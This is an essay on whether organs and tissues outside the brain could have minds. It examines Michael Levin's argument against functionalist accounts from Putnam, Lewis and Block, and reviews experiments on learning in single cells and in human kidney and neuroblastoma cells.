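# Whether organs and other parts of the body could have minds: functionalist criteria for consciousness applied beyond the brain

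## The argument that organs meet our criteria for having a mind

Whether an organ other than the brain could have a mind is a case of the problem of other minds, the question of how anyone can know that another being thinks and feels when nobody observes another's experience. People usually credit one another with minds because of what others do, what they consist of and where they came from. Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University, argues that livers, kidneys and many other tissues qualify on the same grounds, so scientists should take seriously the possibility that they are conscious.

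### The problem of other minds

A person with a toothache knows about it without looking for evidence, but everyone else has to rely on evidence such as groaning, a swollen jaw or a call to the dentist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* reports A. J. Ayer's remark that telepathy would not help, because a telepath who came to share the toothache would have a toothache of her own and would still not be observing the patient's.

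John Stuart Mill gave the traditional answer in 1865. I can infer that other people have feelings because they have bodies like mine, which I know to be the condition of my own feelings, and because they show the outward signs that feelings cause in me. Levin's two preferred criteria, composition and behaviour, are close to Mill's. Critics complained that Mill generalised from a single case, and that nobody could ever check the conclusion. Alec Hyslop, who defends a version of the argument, adds a warning that matters a good deal for organs. We can validly reason that like causes have like effects, but not that like effects have like causes, since behaviour that feelings produce in me might have a purely physical cause in you. Hyslop's version therefore bases the inference on the resemblance between two bodies' inner states rather than between their behaviours.

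Many philosophers now argue that other people have minds because this best explains how they behave, much as electrons best explain certain measurements. Robert Pargetter sees it as an advantage that this reasoning can extend to species whose behaviour is unlike ours. Andrew Melnyk doubts that the reasoning is enough on its own, because gross behaviour provides too little evidence unless we also draw on what we know from our own case.

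### What "mind" covers

A system has phenomenal consciousness, also called experience or sentience, if there is something it is like to be in its current state, such as tasting coffee. Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, admits that he cannot define it without circularity and can only point to it. Access consciousness is the availability of a content for reasoning, report and deliberate control of action. Block gives the example of a person deep in conversation who realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been pounding outside the window for some time. As Block reads the case, the person experienced the noise all along, and at noon it also became available for thought and report.

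Cognition is taking in, processing, storing and acting on information, with or without experience. For example, someone can find the light switch in a familiar room while thinking about dinner. Block mentions a more controlled case in which people count the vowels in a list of words. They may recognise none of the words afterwards, but they are more likely to complete "rea-" as "reason" if that word was on the list. Valence is how good or bad a state is for whoever is in it, as when a burn hurts or a warm bath soothes.

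Block wrote the paper because arguments about consciousness often begin with one of these notions and end with another. The same mistake is possible in an argument about organs, since nearly all the laboratory evidence concerns cognition.

### Levin's argument

Levin, in *My talk on consciousness at the Science of Consciousness 2023*, put the argument as a conditional: if composition and behaviour count as evidence of consciousness in other beings, then they count for many structures in the body too. Spelled out, it runs roughly like this:

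1. People attribute consciousness to other humans, whose experience they cannot observe, on the strength of behaviour, composition and origin.
2. Many organs and tissues outside the brain meet the same criteria. They solve problems and store memories, they use much of the same cellular machinery, and they share the brain's evolutionary and embryonic history.
3. Whoever accepts a criterion as evidence in one case should accept it in another, unless there is a relevant difference between them.
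4. So anyone who relies on these criteria for humans should take seriously the possibility that organs are conscious.

The talk leaves the third premise unstated. In *The Multiple Realizability of Sentience in Living Systems and Beyond*, Rouleau and Levin (2023) state it as a call to end double standards between animals and other systems that respond in similar ways.

In a later written version, Levin, in *A Platonic Space background for questions in consciousness*, speaks of "exactly the same ~4 reasons" but does not list them there. The lists Levin gives elsewhere overlap without quite matching:

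- The 2023 talk opens with composition and behaviour only. It closes with a longer inventory: memory, learning, problem solving, navigation and representation on the side of behaviour, and ion channels, electrical synapses, neurotransmitters, microtubules (protein filaments inside cells) and electric fields on the side of mechanism.
- In Levin and Shanahan's *Discussion with Murray Shanahan 2*, a recorded conversation, the reasons are behaviour (problem solving and valence), mechanism, evolutionary lineage, and Φ, a measure of how far a system's causal power over itself exceeds that of its separate parts.
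- Levin, in *Unconventional Selves*, keeps mechanism, problem solving and evolutionary relationships, leaves out valence, and adds causal emergence, a relative of Φ.
- Levin, in *Unconventional Embodiments of Consciousness*, has microtubule dynamics and "specific kinds of causal architectures" where the other lists have Φ.

Behaviour, mechanism and lineage are the stable core of our criteria for having a mind. Φ differs from them because nobody measures integrated information to decide whether a neighbour is conscious. It comes from a particular theory of consciousness and is only as reliable as that theory. Valence can mean that a state feels good or bad, in which case finding it in a liver would already settle whether the liver has a mind. It can also mean only that the liver moves towards some states and away from others, which is a kind of behaviour.

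A sharper inconsistency concerns composition and origin. Levin's lists count both as evidence, but Rouleau and Levin want scientists to treat both as "irrelevant" to a system's cognitive potential and to judge by observable responses alone. These positions are hard to reconcile because if having a feature makes a hypothesis more probable, lacking it must make the hypothesis less probable, at least slightly. Someone who counts shared ion channels as evidence that the liver has a mind therefore has to count the lack of them as evidence against a mind in other systems.

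The most likely reconciliation is that Levin's lists describe what the audience already believes. Levin tells Shanahan that the conclusion follows "to whatever extent" people are willing to attribute consciousness on such grounds. On this reading the argument is consistent, but it applies only to people who hold the criteria in the form Levin gives them. A neurologist might say that her criterion is a working brain, which a liver lacks. Levin would ask what is special about brains and point to the ion channels. The neurologist could answer that the arrangement of roughly a hundred billion cells matters more than the channels in their membranes. Much of the disagreement comes down to how finely one describes the mechanism, because most tissues look alike at the level of channels but not at the level of circuits. Functionalism, which defines mental states by their causal relations rather than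 their material, gives one way of choosing the level.

### Whether common origin helps

One of Levin's two points about origin concerns development. Every adult was once a single egg cell, and embryology shows no moment at which a mind appears, so Levin holds that we should assume continuity by default and that anyone who believes in a sharp transition should have to explain it. That burden of proof seems fair, but it establishes less about organs than one might think. An ability can develop gradually and still be entirely absent at first, as when children learn to read. The gradual development from egg to thinking adult also includes the formation of a brain, which is not part of the liver's development.

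The other point is evolutionary. Levin stresses that the electrical machinery of ordinary cells is homologous to that of neurons, meaning that both inherited it from a common ancestor. Sober (2000), in *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, worked out when common ancestry supports an inference from one mind to another. Suppose two related species show the same behaviour, and one produces it through a certain mental state. The other might have the same mental state or use a different mechanism. If their remote ancestor lacked the behaviour, a shared mental state could have arisen through a single evolutionary change, whereas two different mechanisms would require at least two. Parsimony therefore favours the shared mental state.

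According to Sober, the advantage disappears if the behaviour evolved separately in the two lineages, and it can disappear if the two creatures differ in the relevant physical states. Organs meet these conditions poorly. The ion channels are homologous, but regulating blood sugar and describing a toothache are not a single behaviour that the liver and brain both inherited. Experience might have arisen with the ancient channels, in which case the liver and brain could both have it, or it might have arisen when some animals organised such cells into brains. Both accounts need only one origin of experience, so neither is more parsimonious. Sober finds a similar stalemate over whether chimpanzees think about other minds, and concludes that only behaviour specific to the disputed ability could settle the question.

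### How much Levin claims

Levin describes the claim as modest. In the 2023 talk, he neither proposes a new theory of consciousness nor tries to support an existing one, and in the written version he refers to "some kind/degree of" consciousness in organs. He also says there that he is not a consciousness researcher and that his laboratory mostly studies behaviour observable from outside. His personal view goes much further, since he thinks that consciousness "goes all the way down" and that a body contains many different minds at once. The argument from shared criteria does not depend on this broader view, so a reader who rejects the view still has to answer the argument.

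Shanahan, an AI researcher, challenged the first premise, arguing that people have no reasons for treating one another as conscious. They just do it, and look for reasons only when they philosophize. If that is right, people's confidence in one another's experience does not come from the listed criteria, so a liver's meeting those criteria would not justify the same confidence. Levin agreed that the criteria are not "solid reasons" and "don't cross the chasm to first-person experience". He uses them to loosen people's intuitions. This large concession fits the modest conclusion much better than any claim that organs probably do have experience.

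### Three conclusions about a liver

"The liver has a mind" could mean at least three things: that the liver has cognition, that it shapes the whole animal's single experience (the contributory thesis), or that it has a separate experience of its own (the partial-subject thesis). The same distinction matters for the gut, where the contributory thesis is much easier to defend.

The liver can illustrate the cognitive claim. It stores sugar after a meal and releases it between meals, which helps keep blood sugar within a narrow range. Levin describes this sort of regulation as navigating a space of physiological states, and suggests that anyone who could sense their own blood chemistry would readily see the liver and kidneys as intelligent agents. In the best case for Levin, experiments would show that a liver learns to anticipate mealtimes and finds new ways to keep blood sugar in range when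 an experimenter blocks the usual ones. It would then be reasonable to say that the liver has cognition, in the sense defined above.

The evidence for the contributory thesis is different. When blood sugar drops, people feel shaky and irritable. When the liver fails, toxins reach the brain and the patient becomes drowsy and confused. So the liver affects what a person experiences, but it does so by changing the conditions under which the brain works, and a liver with little or no cognition could do the same.

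Neither body of evidence does much to support the partial-subject thesis. A liver that feels nothing would be about as likely to regulate sugar skilfully as one that feels something, so skilful regulation barely favours either hypothesis. Rouleau and Levin acknowledge that systems with sensory and motor feedback could in principle produce the same functional outcomes without sentience. Levin also declines to infer the goals or consciousness of xenobots, small swimming clusters of frog cells, from their behaviour. In *On the Conflation of Consciousness and Cognitive Complexity*, a paper mainly about machines, Schleisman and Levin (2026) call the link between cognitive complexity and consciousness "tenuous". They mean partly to warn against dismissing simple systems, and a paralysed patient with an intact mind illustrates the risk. But if the link is weak, a liver's complex regulation is also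 little evidence that it feels anything.

Someone who thinks the liver has a mind could reply that the same objection applies to other people, since a complete account of a person's nerves and muscles would also explain their groaning. This reply has some force, but the human case doesn't rest on behaviour alone. Each of us knows our own mind from the inside, and other people resemble us in nearly every respect, including the brain, and talk about what they feel. The liver shares only some of our parts and a general capacity for regulation. In *The Measurement Problem of Consciousness*, Browning and Veit identify a related problem for consciousness science as a whole. Researchers develop indicators by comparing conscious with unconscious processing in humans, but then use them for the different task of distinguishing conscious organisms from those that are not conscious at all.

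None of this shows that the liver lacks experience. Block allows that some of our subsystems, such as the two hemispheres of the brain, might each have phenomenal consciousness of their own but lack the machinery to reason about it or report it. An organ's failure to report experience is therefore weak evidence that it has none.

Rouleau and Levin (2025), in *Brains and Where Else?*, extend the case by asking which theories of consciousness would apply outside the brain. In a blog post on that paper, *Fundamental and naturalistic panpsychism* (2025), SelfAwarePatterns points out that "conscious" could cover anything that interacts with its environment. Livers would then qualify, but people would still want to know what distinguishes the consciousness of humans and animals from that of livers, so broadening the word doesn't help.

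To get from what organs do to an organ with experience of its own, all of the following have to hold:

1. Organs really learn, remember and solve problems, in a sense that experiments can separate from mere chemical regulation.
2. These abilities, and the machinery behind them, are part of what justifies belief in other human minds, and are not just things that happen to accompany a human brain.
3. They keep their force as evidence in something that has no brain, cannot report and shares only some of a human being's features.
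4. In an organ they go with phenomenal consciousness, and not with cognition alone.
5. The experience belongs to the organ, and not only to the person whose organ it is, which requires that a part of a conscious being can be a subject in its own right.

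## What functionalism requires of a mind

Functionalists compare a liver with a brain by the roles their states play. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the view, a state is a thought, a desire or a pain only because of the part it plays in a whole cognitive system. Rouleau and Levin call their position functionalist and conclude that cognition doesn't need neurons. That follows, but functionalists also have to say what role a mental state plays, and the case for minds in organs is much weaker on that point.

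### Mental states as causal roles

Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) starts with a machine that sells Coke for ten cents. It accepts nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents) and has two internal states. In S1, a dime produces a Coke and leaves the machine in S1, while a nickel produces nothing and moves it to S2. In S2, either coin produces a Coke and returns the machine to S1, and a dime also produces a nickel in change. These rules fully define S2, so it could be the position of a lever or a charge on a capacitor. Functionalists think that wanting and hurting are states of this general kind, defined by a much larger set of rules, though they don't think the machine itself wants anything.

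Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967, proposed that pain is a functional state of a whole organism. A table describes the organism by giving the probability of each next state and each movement for every combination of current state and sensory input. Putnam noted that a table alone excludes nothing, because everything fits some table under some description. He therefore also required an organism that can feel pain to have something like a ranking of outcomes by preference, an ability to learn from experience, and sensors that normally signal damage or danger. Signals from these sensors must rank very low. He also ruled out organisms made up of parts that have the same kind of organisation. A liver is not a whole organism, so anyone using Putnam's hypothesis to argue that livers have minds would first have to extend the hypothesis.

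### Defining pain without mentioning the mind

Mental states are hard to define one at a time. Pain makes people want relief, but what they do about it depends on what they believe will help, so a definition of pain seems to need definitions of desire and belief, which in turn need definitions of other states. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, Lewis (1972) solved this problem with a method from the philosopher Frank Ramsey.

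Lewis imagines a detective explaining that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body. Y set a time bomb in the attic, X met Z in the billiard room, and so on. The listeners have never heard of X, Y or Z, but by the end they know what someone must have done to be X. If the whole story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, then X is Plum.

A theory of the mind can introduce its terms in the same way. Block's miniature theory has skin damage causing pain, pain causing worry and a cry of "ouch", and worry causing a wrinkled brow. Replacing the two mental terms with variables gives this definition:

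x is in pain if and only if there are states F₁ and F₂ such that

- skin damage causes F₁,
- F₁ causes both "ouch" and F₂,
- F₂ causes a wrinkled brow, and
- x is in F₁.

The words "pain" and "worry" have gone, and only damage, noises, brows and causal relations remain. For a full theory T with n mental terms, the definition becomes

x is in pain ⇔ ∃F₁ … ∃Fₙ [T(F₁, …, Fₙ; inputs; outputs) and x has Fᵢ],

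where Fᵢ is the variable that replaced "pain".

Block points out that a simple device with artificial skin, a brow and a tape recording of "ouch" could satisfy the miniature definition without feeling anything. The obvious answer is that the miniature theory leaves out nearly everything people know about pain. Lewis would include every platitude about the causes and effects of mental states that everyone knows and knows everyone else knows. Some of these may be false, so a set of states only has to fit most of them.

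On Lewis's account, mental terms also apply to a system as a group or not at all. If nothing in a system comes close to playing the roles of belief and desire, nothing in it is pain. So matching one of the liver's reactions with one human reaction to injury isn't enough to show that the liver has something like pain, because most of the network of roles has to be filled.

Putnam and Lewis disagree about what pain is. Putnam identifies it with the functional state itself, while Lewis identifies it with whatever occupies the role, presumably a neural state in humans but possibly something else in another species. Lewis's 1980 essay *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* describes a madman whose pain has none of the usual causes and effects. As Schwitzgebel explains in *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide* (2011), Lewis made pain relative to an "appropriate population". Someone is in pain if they are in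 the state that usually occupies the role in that population. Which population is appropriate depends on whether it is ours, whether the individual belongs to it and is typical of it, and whether it is a natural kind such as a species.

This doesn't show that a liver can be in pain. If we count the liver with human beings, it lacks the neural state that occupies the role of pain in them. If we count it with other livers instead, it can be in pain only if some state of livers usually occupies that role, which defenders of liver pain have to show.

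### Why neurons are not required

Putnam's main objection to identifying pain with a brain state was that mammals, reptiles and octopuses would all have to be in the same physical and chemical state when they feel pain, and no creature incapable of pain could be in that state. He admitted that evolution might have produced such a state, since octopus and mammal eyes are almost identical although they developed from different kinds of cells. But the theory is supposed to cover every psychological state, so it fails if even one, such as hunger, has a different chemistry in octopuses and mammals.

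Multiple realizability is the possibility that different physical structures can carry out the same function. Rouleau and Levin's main example is computation, which both silicon chips and living tissue perform. They infer that lacking neurons doesn't rule out cognition, and they are right if functionalism is true. Putnam wondered whether an animal needs a brain to feel pain or whether some ganglia (clusters of nerve cells) would be enough.

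Multiple realizability removes an objection to minds outside the brain, but it doesn't show that any particular organ has one, just as the fact that bridges can be built from wood, stone or steel doesn't show that a particular pile of stones is a bridge. Rouleau and Levin also support the multiple realizability of sentience mostly with examples of cognition, such as systems without neurons that anticipate rewards or avoid stimuli associated with harm. These examples support a conclusion about experience only if we also assume that experience is a matter of function.

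### Checking a liver for pain

In Block's short sketch of pain's role in *What is functionalism*, pain disposes people to say "ouch", makes them wonder whether they are ill, and distracts them. A fuller version would cover damage, avoidance, belief, desire and attention. The table gives a coarse and a fine description of each part of the role and shows whether a liver injured by a toxin fits each one.

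| Part of the role | Coarse description | Liver | Fine description | Liver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage in | Harm brings the state about | Yes: dying cells release chemicals that start inflammation | Sensors report the harm, and the subject ranks it as worse than other outcomes | Doubtful: cells detect harm, but no known process ranks it against alternatives |
| Avoidance out | The state leads to something that limits the harm | Yes: the liver breaks down the toxin and replaces lost cells | The subject withdraws, guards the injury and later avoids the source, even at a cost | No: the liver cannot refuse the blood that comes from the gut |
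| Belief | The state leaves a trace that alters later responses | Yes: repeated doses of some drugs raise the enzymes that break them down | The subject believes that something is wrong and draws conclusions from it | No evidence |
| Desire | The system tends to return to its earlier condition | Yes: it can grow back to roughly its former size | The subject wants the state to end, and what it does depends on what it believes | No evidence |
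| Attention | The response takes resources from other work | Yes: in inflammation the liver makes less albumin, a blood protein, and more of certain defensive proteins | The state competes with other perceptions, so distraction can dull it | No evidence |

The liver meets every criterion under a coarse description of a mental state's functional role but does not clearly meet any under a detailed one, even though the facts about the liver are the same. The claim that an organ meets the functional criteria for a mental state therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies how detailed the description of the role is.

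The coarse description is surely too permissive. A city water network with automatic valves would also satisfy it. When a main bursts, valves close, software records the fault, pumps restore the pressure, and other districts get less water in the meantime. But the fine description may be too strict. A newborn probably draws no conclusions from a belief that something is wrong, yet few people would deny that newborns feel pain. The right description presumably lies between these two, and might include learned avoidance or a willingness to give up a reward to escape harm.

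The same problem arises for learning. Rouleau and Levin describe learning as a system's ability to change its outputs depending on its past inputs. They object that scientists call this "learning" in an animal but "adaptation" in a slime mould, even when the measurements are indistinguishable. The objection is reasonable if the two processes also match when described in more detail. However, some inanimate materials also meet Rouleau and Levin's description, because their response to a force or field depends on what happened to them before. Rouleau and Levin welcome this result, but it is a problem for anyone who hoped to use learning as evidence of experience.

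Requiring an exact match does not avoid the choice either. In the talk *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, the philosopher of biology Godfrey-Smith (2023) argues that functional similarity always comes in degrees. An artificial neuron that responds a millisecond late does roughly, but not exactly, what the original does. He doubts that the idea of a perfect functional duplicate in a different material makes sense.

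### Block's dilemma and the nation of China

Block calls a theory *liberal* if it attributes minds to things that lack them and *chauvinist* if it denies minds to things that have them. In his 1978 paper, he argues that every version of functionalism is one or the other.

The case for liberalism begins with a body that looks human but has a hollow head. Signals from the sense organs switch on lights inside the head, where a group of little men press buttons that control the nerves that produce movement. A card on the wall shows the current state, and each man has one simple task. For example, when the card reads G and light 17 comes on, one man presses button 191 and changes the card to M. Together the men carry out a machine table that describes an actual person, so the body reacts to everything as that person would.

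Block then replaces the little men with the people of China, whose government has agreed to realize a human mind for an hour. Each of a billion citizens has a two-way radio that connects them to the appropriate other citizens and to the artificial body. Satellites display the letter for the current state to everyone. During that hour, the citizens and the artificial body together have the functional organisation of a human being. The system need not go through all its possible inputs and states, because a functional organisation depends partly on what the system *would* do if they were different. If a mental state is just a state in such an organisation, the whole system can be in pain. Block thinks it very doubtful that there is anything it is like to be this system.

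One objection is that a billion people with radios would work too slowly to hold a conversation. Block replies that we might meet intelligent beings whom we could understand only through time-lapse photography. This reply also helps Levin, because many tissues respond over hours or days.

A better functionalist reply is that the intuition is worthless, because a brain doesn't look capable of experience either. People who knew brains only from the outside might find a lump of grey tissue as unpromising as a crowd with radios. Block accepts that intuitions of this kind are suspect but thinks the two cases differ. We know that we have both brains and experience, so we know that brains can support experience, but we don't know that the nation of China can. The body's screams and winces don't show that it can, since the system's designers built it to imitate our behavior.

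Functionalists also appeal to gradual replacement. Suppose surgeons replaced a woman's neurons one at a time with artificial units that did the same job, and her behaviour didn't change. It would be odd if her experience faded. Godfrey-Smith answers that the units would not do exactly the same job. Small differences would accumulate, and her experience might change too.

Lewis (1983) maintains in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* that pain is a feeling, so a theory of what makes a state pain is already a theory of how that state feels. He would therefore reject the question of whether a state could occupy the role of pain, in the appropriate population, and still feel like nothing. His position is consistent, but it will persuade only someone who already accepts that a state's causal role determines whether it is pain.

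I doubt that the China case alone can settle this argument, but the outcome matters little for organs. The case is difficult because the nation of China reproduces the whole functional organisation of a person. A liver reproduces very little of that organisation, so a functionalist who credits the nation with experience has no reason yet to credit a liver with it. If Block is right, even a complete reproduction might lack experience, so a partial resemblance is even weaker evidence of it.

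### The opposite error

Functionalists can be less liberal by taking the roles from scientific psychology rather than from common sense. The theory then includes the hidden steps by which people store memories, compare items and draw inferences. The little men in the hollow head need not go through these steps, so the head no longer automatically counts as having a mind. But Block imagines Martians who read our novels, enjoy our films and trade with us, although their psychologists discover that Martian minds use quite different steps. It would be chauvinist to conclude from this difference that Martians think and enjoy nothing.

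Levin could fairly say that critics treat organs as Block's chauvinist treats Martians, but the comparison is limited. We credit the Martians with minds because they make films, trade and publish philosophy journals, and a liver does nothing comparable that might outweigh its unfamiliar workings.

The description of inputs and outputs raises the same difficulty. If outputs must be movements of arms and legs, the theory denies a mind to a snake-like creature that has one. If anything can be an input or output, Block argues, a rich sheik could manipulate the Bolivian economy until its credits, debits and growth rates had the same causal pattern as his own mental states. Block takes it as given that the economy would still have no mental states.

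Rouleau and Levin also loosen the description of outputs by counting changes in gene activity, physiology or anatomy as behaviour in an unfamiliar space. Their choice is far less arbitrary than the sheik's, because blood sugar is a real quantity that the body regulates. But when researchers have more freedom to choose what counts as an action, it is less surprising that an organ seems to act.

Block mentions a possible solution. A "universal psychology" might discover laws that hold for every creature with a mind, much as biologists discovered laws of inheritance that hold for very different organisms. Levin's research programme, which looks for principles common to cells, animals and machines, is arguably an attempt at this. Block worried about how to decide which systems a universal psychology should cover. If it includes livers from the start, a law that holds for both livers and people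 shows what they have in common, but it doesn't show that livers have minds.

### Roles that evolution selected

The philosopher William Lycan excludes some of the odder cases by requiring that a state have its role as a biological function, and not merely happen to have the right causes and effects. He defended this view, called teleofunctionalism, in his 1987 book *Consciousness*, and still held it at the time of a later exchange, according to the online report *Teleofunctionalism Uber Alles?*

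The condition depends on what a biological function is. *Rethinking Biological Functions* describes the selected-effects account, on which a trait's function is the effect for which selection favoured it. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because selection favoured ancestral hearts that pumped it well. Hearts also produce pressure waves, but that is not their function because selection did not favour them for it. Neither a temporary arrangement of Chinese citizens nor a manipulated economy has such a history.

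Organs such as livers and kidneys easily satisfy the general condition, since they have biological functions, but to have minds they would need the right functions. Selection favoured livers that cleared toxins and regulated blood sugar, and doing either well is not obviously the same as representing damage for a subject that then decides what to do.

The condition also makes laboratory evidence harder to interpret. If a tissue in a dish learns something that no ancestral tissue had a use for, then on the selected-effects account the ability might be a by-product, like the heart's pressure waves. Levin could reply that selection favoured a general flexibility, which the tissue is using in a new situation, just as humans use an older flexibility when they learn to read. Whether that is true of a given tissue depends on its evolutionary history, so skilful performance alone would not settle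 the question.

### Living tissue and nervous systems

Some researchers think that what a mind is made of matters. In the 2025 article *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth defends the view that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. Seth also points out that functionalism doesn't entail that a digital computer could be conscious. That requires computational functionalism, the further claim that some kind of computation is enough for consciousness. Some functions, such as digestion and metabolism, necessarily involve particular material properties, and a computer that simulates digestion doesn't digest anything.

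Seth's view that being alive is necessary for consciousness gives a reason to doubt that present computers are conscious. It gives no reason to exclude the liver, which is alive and metabolises intensively, or to include it, because being alive is only a necessary condition and grass meets it too.

Godfrey-Smith's version is more specific and much less favourable to the idea that organs have minds. It requires a point of view, which evolution produces by linking sensing to action through certain kinds of processing. It also gives a central role to two features of nervous systems: networks of cells that signal to one another across synapses, and large-scale patterns of electrical activity such as brain waves.

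The evidence for brain waves comes partly from experiments on fruit flies in Bruno van Swinderen's laboratory. When a shape moved through a fly's field of view, the researchers recorded oscillations of 20 to 30 cycles per second in its brain. These changed with reward and became much weaker in a sleep-like state. In a later experiment, flies saw a large and a small object that flickered at different rates. Flies usually prefer the larger one, but when the researchers activated a reward circuit to make the smaller one more attractive, the flies attended to it more and their brain oscillations synchronized with its flicker. A fly's brain has only about 200,000 neurons, so Godfrey-Smith thinks the relevant features could be widespread among animals.

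A liver has some large-scale activity, since its cells connect directly through small channels and waves of calcium can spread across the tissue. But it has no synaptic network comparable to a brain's, and nothing obviously like a point of view. Godfrey-Smith rules out plants and bacteria, and would presumably rule out a liver too. The gut is a more serious candidate because it has a large network of neurons and synapses in its wall.

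Godfrey-Smith presents the link between these features and experience as a conjecture. The fly experiments connect brain waves with attention, which is at best a marker of experience. Block also objected that if large-scale rhythms matter so much, the flicker of electric lights should have obvious effects on what people experience. Levin could add, correctly, that studies of animals with nervous systems show how those animals achieve attention and can't rule out another way. But a defender of organs would then need to say what the other way is and find it in an organ.

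### Levin's Platonic view

Levin has a more radical picture of the mind that is easy to confuse with the functionalist argument. He thinks mathematicians discover, rather than invent, facts such as the value of *e*, which would stay the same if the physical constants were different. He suggests that these facts belong to a non-physical realm that also contains active patterns, including kinds of minds, which enter the physical world through suitable bodies. On this view, consciousness is the view from that realm into the physical world, and a brain or a liver is an interface between the two. Levin describes such models as dualist.

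Dualism alone would not make Levin's view incompatible with functionalism. Putnam noted that a body together with a soul could satisfy a machine table. The two views conflict because functionalists think that having a mind consists in having the right organisation, whereas Levin thinks the organisation lets in a mind that is distinct from it.

Levin's argument about organs does not depend on the Platonic picture. He makes it separately, and its premises concern only behaviour, composition and origin. Even if the picture were true, it would not settle whether organs have minds, because one would still have to know which bodies admit which patterns. Levin lists that among the problems he is still working on.

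## Learning, memory and reward in cells and tissues outside the brain

Cells outside the brain keep traces of what has happened to them, and the immune system can keep very specific ones for a lifetime. There is much less evidence that such cells learn to associate one event with another, and almost none that an organ learns from reward without a nervous system. This matters because Levin's argument depends on organs actually learning.

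### Kinds of learning and their controls

In Pavlov's experiments, a dog repeatedly heard a bell just before getting food, and eventually the bell alone made it salivate. This is associative learning. Psychologists call the bell a neutral stimulus before training and a conditioned stimulus afterwards. The food is an unconditioned stimulus because dogs salivate at it without training. The table compares associative learning with three other kinds of learning. To demonstrate any of the four, an experiment has to exclude a simpler explanation.

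| Kind | What changes | Simpler explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | The response to a repeated stimulus weakens | The subject is exhausted or its sensors have stopped working | Show that a different stimulus still gets a full response, or restores the old one |
| Sensitization | The response to a repeated stimulus grows | Some of the earlier stimulus is still present | Remove the stimulus completely, wait, and test again |
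| Associative learning | A neutral stimulus causes a response after occurring together with an unconditioned one | The unconditioned stimulus alone made the subject react to everything | Give other subjects each stimulus alone, and both at unrelated times |
| Reward learning | An action becomes more or less frequent because of its consequences | Rewards made the subject more active in general | Give a partner the same rewards whatever it does, then reverse which action pays |

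Several famous results are less convincing because the experiments lacked controls. *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* describes an experiment in which researchers paired a vibration with electric shocks until a paramecium, a single-celled pond organism, avoided the vibration alone. It kept avoiding the vibration for the rest of its life. But the researchers did not rule out that the shocks by themselves had made the cell avoid any disturbance.

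### Learning in single-celled organisms

*What Can a Cell Remember?* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) describes a classic study, published in 1906, in which the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings repeatedly squirted an irritating dye at *Stentor roeselii*, a trumpet-shaped cell that anchors itself in ponds. The cell first bent away, then used its cilia to spit water at the pipette, and finally contracted into its holdfast. When it emerged about half a minute later and met the dye again, it contracted at once, and after several more rounds it swam away. Before 2019, the only serious attempt to repeat the experiment, in the 1960s, used a different species and failed. Jeremy Gunawardena's group repeated it with *S. roeselii* in 2019 and confirmed that the cell changes its response. This is not associative learning, since there was only one stimulus, but the cell's recent past clearly affected what it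 did.

In the 1950s, Beatrice Gelber reported evidence that paramecia can learn to associate a wire with food. She repeatedly dipped a wire coated with bacteria, which paramecia eat, into their water, and then found that they gathered around a clean wire. Critics replied that bacteria left in the water could have attracted them. Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021), in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, argue that these criticisms are open to reinterpretation and that biologists should look again at whether single cells can learn associations. Their argument supports running new experiments more than it supports Gelber's conclusion.

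De la Fuente, Bringas and colleagues (2019) describe a more recent experiment in *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae*. Amoebae normally crawl towards the negative pole of an electric field, so the researchers put a peptide that attracts them at the positive pole. Afterwards, many of the cells crawled towards the positive pole in the field without the peptide, and kept doing so for about 44 minutes on average. This looks much more like association than Jennings's result does.

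These organisms have to find food and escape danger by themselves, while a liver cell does not. All cells with a nucleus descend from free-living ancestors, so human cells may have inherited some of the same machinery. They may also have lost abilities that a cell inside a body no longer needs, much as cave fish have lost their eyes. Only experiments on human cells can show which abilities they have kept.

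### Spaced pulses in kidney cells

In the nineteenth century, Hermann Ebbinghaus memorized lists of nonsense syllables and found that study is remembered better when it is spread over several sessions than when the same amount is done in one. Bees, fruit flies and sea slugs show this spacing effect too. In *The massed-spaced learning effect in non-neural human cells*, Kukushkin, Carney and colleagues (2024) looked for it in two human cell lines, SH-SY5Y from a neuroblastoma (a tumour of immature nerve cells) and HEK293 from embryonic kidney.

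The researchers gave the cells a gene for luciferase, the enzyme that makes fireflies glow. A DNA switch controls the gene, and the protein CREB turns that switch on. They chose a version of luciferase that cells quickly destroy, so the light shows how active the switch is at the time rather than how much enzyme has built up.

The "training" consisted of three-minute pulses of forskolin, a phorbol ester called TPA, or both. In the cell lines, forskolin activated protein kinase A and TPA activated protein kinase C. Serotonin activates the same two enzymes in a sea slug's neurons when the slug learns from a shock.

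After four hours, neuroblastoma cells given four pulses of both drugs, ten minutes apart, had about 1.4 times as much luciferase as cells given one pulse. After 24 hours they had 2.8 times as much, because the effect of one pulse had faded while the effect of four had hardly changed. With TPA alone, after 24 hours, one pulse had raised luciferase 29% above the level in untreated cells, and four pulses had raised it 391%.

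Four three-minute pulses deliver more drug than one, so to test the effect of spacing, the researchers compared them with a single twelve-minute pulse. The spaced pulses produced significantly more luciferase a day later, with either drug alone and with the two combined. The best gap between pulses was ten minutes for TPA and for the combination, and twenty for forskolin. Two pulses of TPA, given as far apart as the first and last of the four, did not produce a lasting response, so the number of pulses mattered as well as the total length of training.

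The kidney cells, HEK293, showed the same advantage for spaced pulses of TPA. This check was important because a tumour of immature nerve cells is an odd example of non-neural tissue. HEK293 is not a perfect choice either, since Gerry Shaw and colleagues argued in 2002 that it unexpectedly resembles neurons. Kukushkin has offered to bet that any other cell line would show the effect, which seems reasonable because so many cell types share the pathway.

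The team also tested the pathway from the two kinases to CREB, in which the enzyme ERK relays the signal. Straight after training, both ERK and CREB were more active in cells that had received spaced pulses. A drug that blocks CREB brought the ratio of spaced to massed responses close to one, but CREB switches on the light used to measure the response, so this result mainly confirms how the reporter works. Blocking ERK is more informative, because ERK acts earlier in the chain. An ERK blocker reduced the response to spaced pulses when the team washed the drug out an hour after training. When they left it in for 24 hours, it raised luciferase even in untrained cells, though the ratio of spaced to massed responses still fell.

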